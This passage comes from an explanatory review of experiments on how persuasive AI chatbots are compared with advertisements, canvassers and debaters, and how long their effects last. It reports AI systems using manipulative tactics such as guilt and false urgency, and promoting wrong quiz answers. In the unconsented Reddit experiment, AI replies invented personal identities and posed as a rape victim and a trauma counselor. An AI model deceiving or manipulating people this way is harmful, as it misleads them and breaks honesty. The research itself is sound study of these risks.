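The study also measured how often the AI tried to manipulate people (propensity) separately from how much it changed them (efficacy). Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the AI given manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of responses from the AI given only a goal. Yet the AI with manipulative instructions flipped 49% of opposing beliefs, compared with 46% for the other, a difference that was not significant.

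Beliefs changed less often in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, so they can't show which tactics work. For example, an AI might use guilt mainly with people who are already resisting, which would make guilt look counterproductive.

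Manipulative instructions did make a significant difference in three of the study's 12 comparisons between the two versions. These three were for strengthened beliefs in finance and both kinds of belief change in health. The researchers did not count tactics in either domain, because they had checked the language model's judgments only on policy conversations. The finding that propensity did not predict efficacy therefore rests mostly on policy and may not hold for health. The model's judgments were 95% accurate on clear examples, but they matched non-experts' labels only 57% of the time on a deliberately difficult set. In a small sample from that set, experts agreed little with either the model or the non-experts.

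### "Four times" an advertisement

The best-known comparison with advertising comes from Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In August and September 2024, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a conversation with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, conversations of about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. AEI describes this as roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

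Nobody in the experiment watched an advertisement. The figure for advertising came from the older studies, and a ratio of four implies that it was about 1 point. Those studies involved different people, candidates and questions, so the same advertisements might have had a different effect on Trump voters in 2024. The AI was about eight times as effective if that effect was 0.5 points, and about twice as effective if it was 2 points. The absolute difference varies less, from 3.4 points to 1.9.

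Persuasion can vary greatly between elections. When the researchers repeated the study in Canada and Poland in 2025, the AI's effects were two to three times as large as in the US. The researchers suggest this may be because Americans already knew a great deal about Trump. If so, advertisements might also have had less effect in 2024 than in 2016, and the AI's true advantage could be greater than fourfold.

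The 3.9-point estimate also has a weakness, because the experiment had no neutral control group. Each AI's effect was measured as the change from before the conversation to after it. Some of that change may be regression to the mean, especially because many participants started at one end of the scale. Comparing the two groups removes this problem but combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposite sides. For example, the share intending to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked with the pro-Harris AI, but the gap between the two groups was 3.1 points.

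The researchers described their results more cautiously than the headlines did. In a passage quoted in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they write that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US. This is consistent with the fourfold ratio, because an effect four times the size of a very small one is still small.

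The Canadian and Polish experiments also give some indication of what a leaflet might achieve. In both, the AI was substantially less persuasive when it was told to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the AI supporting Pierre Poilievre raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without. In Poland, telling the AI not to personalize its arguments made no significant difference. If persuasion depends on facts and not on personalization, a leaflet might achieve much of the same effect. But the AI without facts was also told to avoid reasoned argument, so the missing facts may not explain the whole drop.

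### Advertisements in the same experiment

Researchers don't need to take an advertising effect from another study if they randomly assign some of their own participants to watch an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did this in two experiments with 10,417 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In the first, a chatbot and a teacher in a three-minute video both argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Compared with an unrelated video, the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.35.

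The second experiment compared a newer chatbot with real campaign advertisements, 30 to 60 seconds long, on three issues. The advertisements and the chatbot raised support by almost exactly the same amount, and the 95% interval for the difference extended about 2 percentage points in either direction. On the five-point scale, the advertisements had a slightly larger effect.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) then tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found the chatbots more persuasive than advertising. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, about 1.5 times the 13.5 points for an advertisement. Even the weakest model raised it by 18.8 points.

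This is the only direct comparison with advertising in the 2026 study. The researchers also planned to show an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault left viewers with a blank page. They therefore borrowed a figure from their 2025 study, in which a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two samples reduced that figure to 5.9. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, which is 1.4 times the advertisement's effect before the adjustment and 2.3 times the effect after it. The adjustment made this much difference even though the samples differed only slightly on the characteristics measured and the two studies had almost the same setting, so a figure borrowed from another election is likely to be less reliable still.

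The researchers attribute the change since 2025 to better models, which is plausible, but the conversations also became longer. The chatbot typically wrote 614 words in the first 2026 experiment, compared with 281 in the second 2025 experiment. An older model might have done better with more words, and neither study tested this.

### Minutes, people and dollars

A conversation takes more of a person's time than an advertisement does. The pro-Harris AI moved Trump voters by about 0.65 points per minute. If the older advertisements lasted 30 seconds and had an effect of 1 point, they moved people by 2 points per minute, about three times as much. The immigration advertisement also had a larger effect per minute than the chatbots. Its effect of 13.5 points took at most a minute, so to match it, the chatbots would have needed to produce their 20.3 points in a minute and a half or less. Most people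 would take longer than that just to read 614 words.

Effect per minute exaggerates the strength of advertising, though, because 12 advertisements in a row would hardly have 12 times the effect of one. A fairer test would give both methods the same amount of time. The three-minute video of the teacher comes closest to this, and it did about as well as the chatbot.

The number of people who will start a conversation matters more to a campaign. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by advertising a chatbot through Meta, Facebook's parent company, and offering $1 to anyone who talked with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If each conversation raised support by 5 percentage points, the effect remaining five weeks after the first experiment, the campaign would gain about 0.04 percentage points of support among everyone it reached.

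The researchers also estimated the cost of persuading one person:

cost per person persuaded = cost of one view or conversation / (effect in the experiment × share of that effect that survives outside it)

They put the cost at $100 for YouTube video advertisements and $48 to $74 for chatbots, but assumed that only 1% of the advertisement's effect would survive outside the experiment, compared with 100% of the chatbot's. The 1% was the lowest estimate from a survey of 12 experts, whose median estimate was 14% and highest 60%. The next table applies the same share to both methods, using the researchers' figures of 5 cents per view, $2.39 to $3.68 per conversation and an effect of 5 percentage points for each.

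| Share of effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–$120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

The published comparison compares the highest figure for advertisements with the lowest figure for chatbots. With equal shares, advertisements are 48 to 74 times cheaper. If chatbots are now 1.5 times as effective as advertisements, advertisements are 32 to 49 times cheaper.

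More of a chatbot's effect may survive, because someone who types replies is paying attention, while someone waiting for a video to start may look away. The researchers chose the 1% because campaigns often have minimal effects in practice and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Meta engaged with it less than the paid survey-takers did. Even if the chatbot kept its full effect, advertisements would be cheaper as long as they kept more than about 2% of theirs.

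Almost all of the chatbot's cost comes from recruiting people. Running the model costs only about 5 cents per conversation. A company whose chatbot people already use would not have to recruit them, so with an effect of 5 percentage points, it could persuade someone for $1. But that assumes users would take part in a conversation devoted to persuasion. Kalla's stealth chatbot, which inserted its arguments into ordinary use, raised support by only about 1 percentage point in eight weeks.

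## Is AI more persuasive than people?

Campaigns and charities also persuade through people, who knock on doors, make phone calls and answer messages. Whether AI does better depends on who those people are, how hard they try and whether they have to type. Hölbling and colleagues pooled studies comparing AI with human persuaders and found almost no difference on average (a standardized effect of 0.02), but that average covers very different groups of people and is a poor guide to any one of them. Hackenburg and Ibrahim pointed out that earlier research had compared AI with political messages written by non-experts on crowdsourcing sites. Those messages can be of poor quality, so a campaign that already employs a good writer learns little from the comparison.

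### "81% higher odds" in a debate

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an early comparison of AI and human persuasion in live conversation. In the study, 900 Americans debated propositions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant received a side at random and had ten minutes to argue for it against another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents saw the participant's age, gender, politics and other basic details. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

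When GPT-4 had the personal details, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human (95% interval 26% to 161%). These are the odds of finishing above any given point on the scale. If half of those who debated a human finished above some point, their odds would be 1, and the odds for those who debated GPT-4 would be 1.81. So 64% of the GPT-4 group (1.81 / 2.81) would finish above that point, a difference of 14 percentage points, with an interval from about 6 to 22. The same odds ratio would mean a difference of 11 percentage points if 20% of those who debated a human finished above that point, and 8 if 80% did.

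Some journalists misinterpreted these numbers. Gizmodo reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive" than humans, and Ticong (2025), in *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*, wrote that it was "81% more likely to shift opinions". The 64.4% is the odds ratio converted to a probability. It estimates how often GPT-4 would be more persuasive than a human if we compared one debate by each and ignored ties. Two equally persuasive debaters would each score 50%.

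A simpler analysis by Salvi and colleagues put GPT-4's advantage at 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of that came from the humans doing badly. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper covering the first 820 participants, reports that people moved 0.14 points towards GPT-4's side when it had their personal details, and 0.22 points away from a human opponent's side. The researchers suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by arguing for their assigned side. If so, the debate format made it hard for anyone to persuade, and GPT-4 led mostly because people did not move away from its side as they did from a human's.

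The human opponents also had no prize to compete for. They were survey-takers from Prolific, a website for paid research, who received about $3 for taking part and had three or four minutes for each stage of the debate. Many had to defend a view they didn't hold, although the result was similar among opponents who agreed with their assigned side.

Without the personal details, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than the humans (22% higher odds, with an interval from −16% to +77%). The evidence that personalization made the difference is weaker than the paper originally reported. A significant result with personal details and a non-significant one without them don't show that the two differ, and the direct comparison contained an error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) changed the comparison's p-value from 0.04 to 0.07, which is no longer significant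 by the usual standard, and advised caution about crediting personalization.

### Persuaders with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid when they succeeded. (Other papers often cite this study under Philipp Schoenegger's name.) People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted during the quiz with a persuader, either Claude or another participant. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to promote the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

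Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude promoted it and 59.9% when a human did, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). The promoted answer was random, so chance (50%) is a fair baseline. Claude raised the rate about 17.5 points above it, and humans about 10. The gap between Claude and humans was widest for wrong answers. Accuracy was 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone, 62.4% when a human promoted wrong answers, and 55.1% when Claude did.

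Even with a bonus to motivate them, the human persuaders averaged 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Fourteen words is barely enough to state an answer and one reason for it, so these humans were a modest baseline.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points on the first question and falling by about a point with each further question, which would leave about 4 by the tenth. The humans' success stayed level. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude was promoting a wrong answer. People who had remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one were less likely to follow its advice afterwards. This exploratory finding suggests that testing a single short conversation can overstate how persuasive an AI is if people would learn to distrust it.

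Results also varied by model. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the humans, although it was better at promoting wrong answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the question types that both experiments shared.

### A weak baseline on Reddit

The most dramatic ratio in this literature comes from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. *Can AI Change Your View?*, their anonymous summary, reports that deltas went to 17% of ordinary AI replies, 18% of replies tailored to the poster's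 inferred characteristics, and 9% of replies from a model trained on successful past replies. The human baseline was 2.7%, so the AI seemed to be three to six times as persuasive.

That baseline was the success rate of all direct replies by human users. The forum requires direct replies to challenge the poster's view, but they don't have to be carefully written. The AI, by contrast, wrote 16 drafts for each post and published the one that another model judged best. It also skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events. If half of the human replies were throwaway remarks that never earned deltas, the serious ones would have succeeded 5.4% of the time, and the AI's 18% would be about three times as high instead of nearly seven.

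The experimenters randomly assigned posts to the three versions of the AI, so comparisons between the versions are sound. These show no clear benefit from personalization. The experimenters did not randomly assign posts to AI or human persuaders, but they did check that the AI's advantage was not due to replying quickly. They discarded the 583 of 1,061 posts that later disappeared from the forum. If people were more likely to delete a post when they disliked the replies, the success rate among the remaining posts would be too high.

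The AI also had an advantage over honest people because it could invent a personal background. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analyzed 1,532 of the AI's comments and found that it claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality, in 42.9% of them and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. A language model has no such identity or experience. We can't tell how much these inventions helped, because every version of the AI was free to use them, and some human users may have made things up as well. But part of the gap could come from the AI inventing personal details more often than people did.

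The experiment drew strong criticism because nobody had consented to it and the AI had posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counselor. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning. The team told 404 Media through the university that it would not publish the results. The summary's claim that the AI outperformed nearly all individual users relies on the same unrandomized comparison.

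### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the best human persuaders they could recruit. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four experiments in which 6,923 persuadees had 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy, legalize assisted suicide or raise the pension age. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Persuadees did not know whether they were talking with a human or an AI.

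The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with the neutral chat. The last column is the AI's average effect divided by the group's effect.

| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect | AI's effect as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited from Prolific | 4.7 pp | 3.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them; issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 2.0 |
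| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debaters; about 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 1.7 |
| Coached debaters | Elite debaters after using a coaching tool | 9.7 pp | 1.4 |
| AI | Told to persuade with information | 13.9 pp | 1.0 |

A headline writer could truthfully report that AI is three times as persuasive as people or 1.4 times as persuasive, depending on whether the people are random laypeople or coached debaters. Those two groups differ by 5.0 points, more than the 4.2 points between coached debaters and the AI. The multiples are approximate because the AI's 13.9 is an average over two experiments and the canvassers took part in another. In the canvassers' experiment, the AI beat them by 5.9 points (interval 4.3 to 7.5), a little less than the table implies.

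Lack of effort does not plausibly explain the experts' results. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners, and the experts could win £1,000 bonuses. They could choose their issues and research them in advance. The researchers looked for signs that people tired over a run of conversations and found none.

Before the coaching, though, the experts had very little feedback. The debaters each held about five practice conversations with real persuadees but did not learn how much they had changed anyone's views. The tournament winners learned only whether they had reached the next round. Without seeing their results, both groups may have practised without learning what worked. The AI had, in a sense, already been coached, because it was instructed to use the strategy that had worked best for changing attitudes in an earlier experiment with tens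 of thousands of people.

The coaching tool made up for some of this. Debaters could review their record, practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments in their conversations. Their effect was 1.4 points larger than that of debaters in the first experiment. Some of that gain may come from chance or from differences between the two experiments, and a few weeks of feedback might have added more. Still, the coached debaters are the most demanding human baseline anyone has tried in this kind of experiment, and the AI was comfortably more persuasive than they were.

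### The AI at human speed

An AI can write a long, detailed reply in seconds. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that wrote and replied at about the pace of the debaters in the first experiment, who averaged 51 words and about 92 seconds per message.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models were bad at counting words. Some kept writing too much and others too little. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length each day so that each model's average would reach 51 by the end:

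target for the day = (51 − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model had averaged 57 words by the halfway point, its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5, or 45 words.

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 percentage points. The number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Persuadees' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by only 6 or 7. They also found the slowed AI more humanlike.

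Groups of humans and versions of the AI that made more factual claims were also more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no statistically significant difference between humans and AI. This is consistent with the AI being more persuasive because it supplies more information, but doesn't prove it, since groups that made more claims also wrote more words and probably differed in other ways. The speed test doesn't isolate the effect of claims either, because it changed length and delay together. Making more claims also didn't guarantee accuracy, as some models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate.

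One reasonable reading of the tie is that slowing the AI removes an advantage it will always have in practice. Nobody who uses a chatbot to persuade will tell it to wait 92 seconds and stop at 51 words. A campaign or a regulator cares about the effect of a whole conversation, and on that measure the full-speed AI wins by about 4 points. Even the tie would matter to an employer, because a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 at the canvassers' hourly rate, while running a model for one costs pennies, and the model can hold thousands of conversations at once.

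With the same number of words and the same time to reply, the AI did as well as very good debaters and no better. The speed test therefore gives no support to the kind of system that people who worry about superhuman persuasion often imagine, one that understands human psychology better than any human does and finds words nobody could resist. A system that wins by volume should also run into limits, because readers can only absorb so much. There is a hint of this in the results, since the slowed AI kept about 70% of its usual effect with a third of the claims.

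Both readings fit the data because they answer different questions. The 0.0 difference is also imprecise. Other differences in the study have intervals of about 1.6 points on either side, so either the AI or the debaters could have a small advantage per word. The slowed AI's length and delay were based on the debaters before coaching. If coaching taught the debaters to write more or faster, the AI matched their result while writing less or more slowly than they did.

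The two earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI's advantage comes from writing more. In the quiz, Claude wrote five times as much as the humans, which fits that explanation, but the analysis by Liu and colleagues pointed more clearly to Claude's use of emphatic words such as "completely" and "totally". In the debates, GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and it did at least as well as the humans while writing less. AI may therefore be more persuasive per word than an ordinary survey-taker but not than a coached debater.

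### Typing and talking

Everyone in these experiments typed, which suits a language model better than a debater or a fundraising canvasser. World championship debaters train to speak, and canvassers typically work face to face, where they can see someone's expression and hear hesitation. The chat software slowed people down further because it blocked all participants from pasting text, to stop them from using AI, and kept human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker who answers messages for a living would have prepared passages to paste.

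If the AI's lead comes from producing more words, it should narrow when the debate is spoken. The debaters wrote 51 words in 92 seconds, or about 33 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. Ordinary speech runs at roughly 150 words a minute. For people to follow it, an AI would have to speak at about the same pace as a person, so it would lose most of its advantage in speed. No experiment described here has tested this prediction.

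Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies that suggest other features of speech matter less than we might expect. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In the other, careful, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Those findings concern warmth and presence, though, not the effect of letting a human say four times as much in a minute. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with. A friend, a doctor or a local priest might do much better, and the researchers acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust.

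### "More than 3x" a fundraiser

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children, and its human persuaders had raised money for the charity professionally. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of these canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral subject, and then decided how much of their £1 bonus to give. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked well in earlier research on getting people to act.

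Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.6. Claude's effect was therefore 14.7 points larger than the canvassers' and 3.2 times the size, which is the ratio behind "more than 3x".

As in the comparison with advertisements, the ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the number it divides by is small and imprecise. A little algebra shows how much this matters:

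ratio = AI's effect / canvassers' effect = 1 + difference / canvassers' effect

Unlike the canvassers' effect, the difference doesn't depend on how much the control group gave, because it comes from directly comparing people who talked with Claude and people who talked with canvassers. In the next table, the difference stays at 14.7 while the canvassers' effect is set to the bottom, middle and top of its interval.

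| Canvassers' effect | AI's effect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 pp | 16.2 pp | 14.7 pp | 10.8 |
| 6.6 pp | 21.3 pp | 14.7 pp | 3.2 |
| 11.6 pp | 26.3 pp | 14.7 pp | 2.3 |

The same difference could mean that the AI is twice as effective as a canvasser or more than ten times as effective. The table understates the uncertainty, because the difference has its own interval. An earlier version of the paper reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 points, a ratio of 2.7. The interval for the canvassers' effect began at 0.0, so the ratio had no upper limit, but the interval for the difference ran from 6.4 to 15.1 points. Readers of either version could be confident that Claude raised more money than the canvassers, but not that it was three times as effective.

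The ratio also compares how much each persuader increased donations, which is easy to confuse with the total people gave. Suppose people gave 40 pence after a neutral chat. They would have given about 47 pence after talking with a canvasser and 61 after talking with Claude. Claude's effect would still be 3.2 times as large as the canvasser's, but the charity would receive only 1.3 times as much money.

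The sums were small, and people were giving away a bonus they had only just received. AppcoUK's past donors gave about £36.50 each on average, from their own money. Persuading a stranger to do that may take other skills, such as earning trust or overcoming suspicion of a charity worker at the door, which the canvassers had little chance to use in the experiment. When the researchers offered participants another bonus months later, they could no longer detect an effect on giving.

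## How long do the effects last?

Researchers measured most of the effects described so far within minutes of the conversation. To find out what remains later, they invite the same people to answer the same questions again after days, weeks or months. Retention is the share of the immediate effect that is still there:

retention = effect at follow-up / immediate effect

Both effects are differences between the treated group and the control group at the same moment. This matters because the control group's opinions can change too. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 on a 0 to 100 scale in both groups. Just after a persuasive conversation, it is 63 in the treated group and still 50 in the control group. Ten months later, after some favorable news, it is 58 in the treated group and 56 in the control group. Treated people are 8 points above where they started, but the effect of the conversation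 is 2 points. The effect has fallen by 11 points, 6 from the rise in the control group and 5 from the decline in the treated group.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues re-contacted the people from their comparison of AI with human persuaders. In the three experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people (about 69%) again rated the issues they had discussed five to ten months earlier (median ten). AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9). The researchers had not preregistered a plan for this follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects, which left them less room to pick a flattering analysis.

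The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, but it may not have been zero, since its interval reaches 1.9, the estimate for AI. The direct comparison is better evidence that AI stayed ahead. It put AI's lead at 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4), and this estimate is more precise than the estimate of either effect because it doesn't depend on the control group, which was fairly small.

After ten months, AI's lead over people had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio between their effects had risen from 1.8 to nearly 5. A headline writer could therefore describe AI as five times as persuasive as people, even though both effects were small by then.

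The researchers calculated that 14% of AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans' effect. The intervals are so wide that the true shares could easily be the same. Still, AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans' did, which counts against a reasonable expectation that it would. Opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend to fade faster, and AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections.

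### Shorter follow-ups

Other teams followed up after one or two months. The best-known claim of a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered them personalized evidence against it. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI. The table compares this study with three others, with a dash for each missing figure.

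| Study and method | Immediate effect | Delay | Later effect | Retention | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues: AI | 12.9 pp | 5–10 months | 1.9 pp | 14% | 69% |
| Same study: human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 5–10 months | 0.4 pp | 5% | 69% |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues: AI, first set of conversations | 8.8 pp | 1 month | 3.2 pp | 36% | – |
| Same study: AI, second set | 9.0 pp | 1 month | 3.8 pp | 42% | – |
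| Same study: written message | 6.1 pp | 1 month | 3.0 pp | 50% | – |
| Chen and colleagues: chatbot | 0.36 scale points | 5 weeks | 0.21 | 57% | 65% |
| Same study: teacher's video | 0.35 scale points | 5 weeks | 0.20 | 56% | 64% |
| Costello and colleagues: AI | belief down about 20% | 2 months | about the same | about 100% | – |

The conversation's effect was initially 41% larger than the written message's, but a month later the two were almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.0 points. The drop in the conversation's lead was statistically significant, though the later estimates are imprecise and either method could still have been ahead by a point or two. A campaign that contacts people a month before a vote might do about as well with a leaflet.

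Retention also depends on the unit. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's 57% retention is based on the average of three questions answered on a five-point scale. The researchers also scored each answer as support or no support. By that measure, the chatbot raised support across the three questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points at first and 5.3 after five weeks, so 43% of the effect remained.

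### Who comes back

People who answer a second survey differ from people who don't. In the study by Chen and colleagues, those who returned after five weeks were older than the original sample (41 on average, compared with 39), more often white (68%, compared with 61%) and initially slightly less favorable to the tuition policy. The groups being compared still resembled one another on these characteristics, so the comparison was probably fair for the people who returned, but it may not describe the third who didn't.

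Dropout is a bigger problem when it differs between the groups, because random assignment then no longer ensures that they are comparable. After five weeks, about 32% of the control group in that study were missing, compared with 36% of those who had watched the teacher's video. Even this small difference could bias the result if the video annoyed some opponents of the policy so much that they ignored the second invitation. The remaining viewers would then look more persuaded than they were.

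Researchers can bound this problem by deleting people from the group with less dropout until both groups have lost the same share. Here that means deleting about 6% of the control group's returners, in one calculation the least supportive and in another the most supportive. If the control group averaged 2.6 on the five-point scale (roughly where the sample started on tuition), deleting people who answered 1 would raise that average by 0.10, and deleting people who answered 5 would lower it by about 0.15. The video's later effect of 0.20 could then be anything from 0.10 to 0.34. These assumptions are extreme, but they show that a four-point gap in dropout could hide or create half of a small effect.

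Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found no difference in return rates between people who had talked with AI and those who had talked with humans. AI's lead also held both when they gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who didn't return and when they calculated bounds on the size of the lead.

Retention can mislead even if dropout is equal across the treatment and control groups. Suppose half the participants in an experiment are politically engaged. A conversation moves them by 4 points, and they keep all of it. It moves everyone else by 16 points, and they keep half. The immediate effect averages 10 points and the lasting effect averages 6, so retention is 60%. If only the engaged people answer the second survey, a researcher who divides their lasting effect (4) by the original average (10) gets a retention of 40%, even though everyone who answered kept the full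 effect.

The remedy is to calculate both effects from the same people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this, so their immediate effects of 12.9 and 7.3 points come from the same conversations they followed up months later. In the example, this method would give 100%, which is correct for the engaged people but still wrong for the whole sample. The 57% for Chen and colleagues apparently uses a different sample for each effect, since almost everyone answered the first set of questions but only two-thirds answered the second.

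### No single half-life fits

With only two measurements, it is tempting to assume exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same share of its size every month. The half-life h is the time it takes to fall by half:

effect after t months = immediate effect × (1/2)^(t/h)

h = t × ln 2 / ln(immediate effect / effect after t months)

AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months. If the decay was exponential, the half-life was 10 × 0.693 / ln(6.79), or about 3.6 months. At that rate, 83% of the effect should remain after one month. In one study, 36% and 42% remained after about a month, and in another, 57% did.

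The uncertainty in the 1.9 estimate doesn't explain the mismatch. Its interval implies half-lives of 2.0 to 5.1 months, so between 71% and 87% of the effect would remain after one month. Some people waited less than ten months, but even if all of them had waited only five months, the predicted share would be 68%.

The reverse calculation is even less accurate. If an effect lost 58% to 64% of its size every month, 12.9 points would shrink to less than 0.01 after ten months, far below 0.4, the lower end of the researchers' interval.

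The studies differed in their AI models, instructions and participants, so the newer systems may have had more lasting effects. More likely, persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly. Part of the immediate effect may come from people having the arguments fresh in mind, which can't last, while a few people change their opinion permanently. For example, if 15% of an effect were permanent and the rest halved every 17 days, 40% would remain after one month and 15% after ten. Many other curves would fit these two points equally well. To tell them apart, researchers would need to survey the same people several times, perhaps after a week, a month, three months and a year.

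Some effects fade even sooner. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with either a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy or another bot about cats and dogs. The first bot made people feel much warmer towards Republicans, but most of this effect was gone a week later. Dropout is an unlikely explanation, since 924 of 1,104 people returned and the return rate did not differ between the groups.

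### The conspiracy study

The conspiracy result stands out because the effect hardly faded. The original paper, as quoted by Nieman Lab, reported that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". The 20% drop in belief is relative, so a person who rated their belief at 80 out of 100 would typically have dropped to about 64.

The evidence on how long the effects last comes from only part of the full sample. According to the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, the analysis covers 2,094 people in two studies, but the follow-ups after ten days and two months were part of the first study, which had 748 people. Dropout would reduce that number further.

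The correction followed an editorial expression of concern in the journal *Science*. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied their participant screening rules as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The description of the corrected data still includes the claim that the effect remained after two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. The immediate effect therefore looks solid. The two-month claim would be stronger if another team repeated the follow-up with a large sample.

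If the effect on conspiracy beliefs does last, the subject may be the reason. Someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may rarely hear it defended again, but people keep hearing both sides of an argument about immigration or the pension age, and each new argument can weaken the effect of one conversation. Personalized evidence might also be easier to remember. No experiment described here distinguishes between these explanations, so it would be unwise to apply the two-month result to political persuasion, or the political results to conspiracy theories.

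### "No detectable decay"

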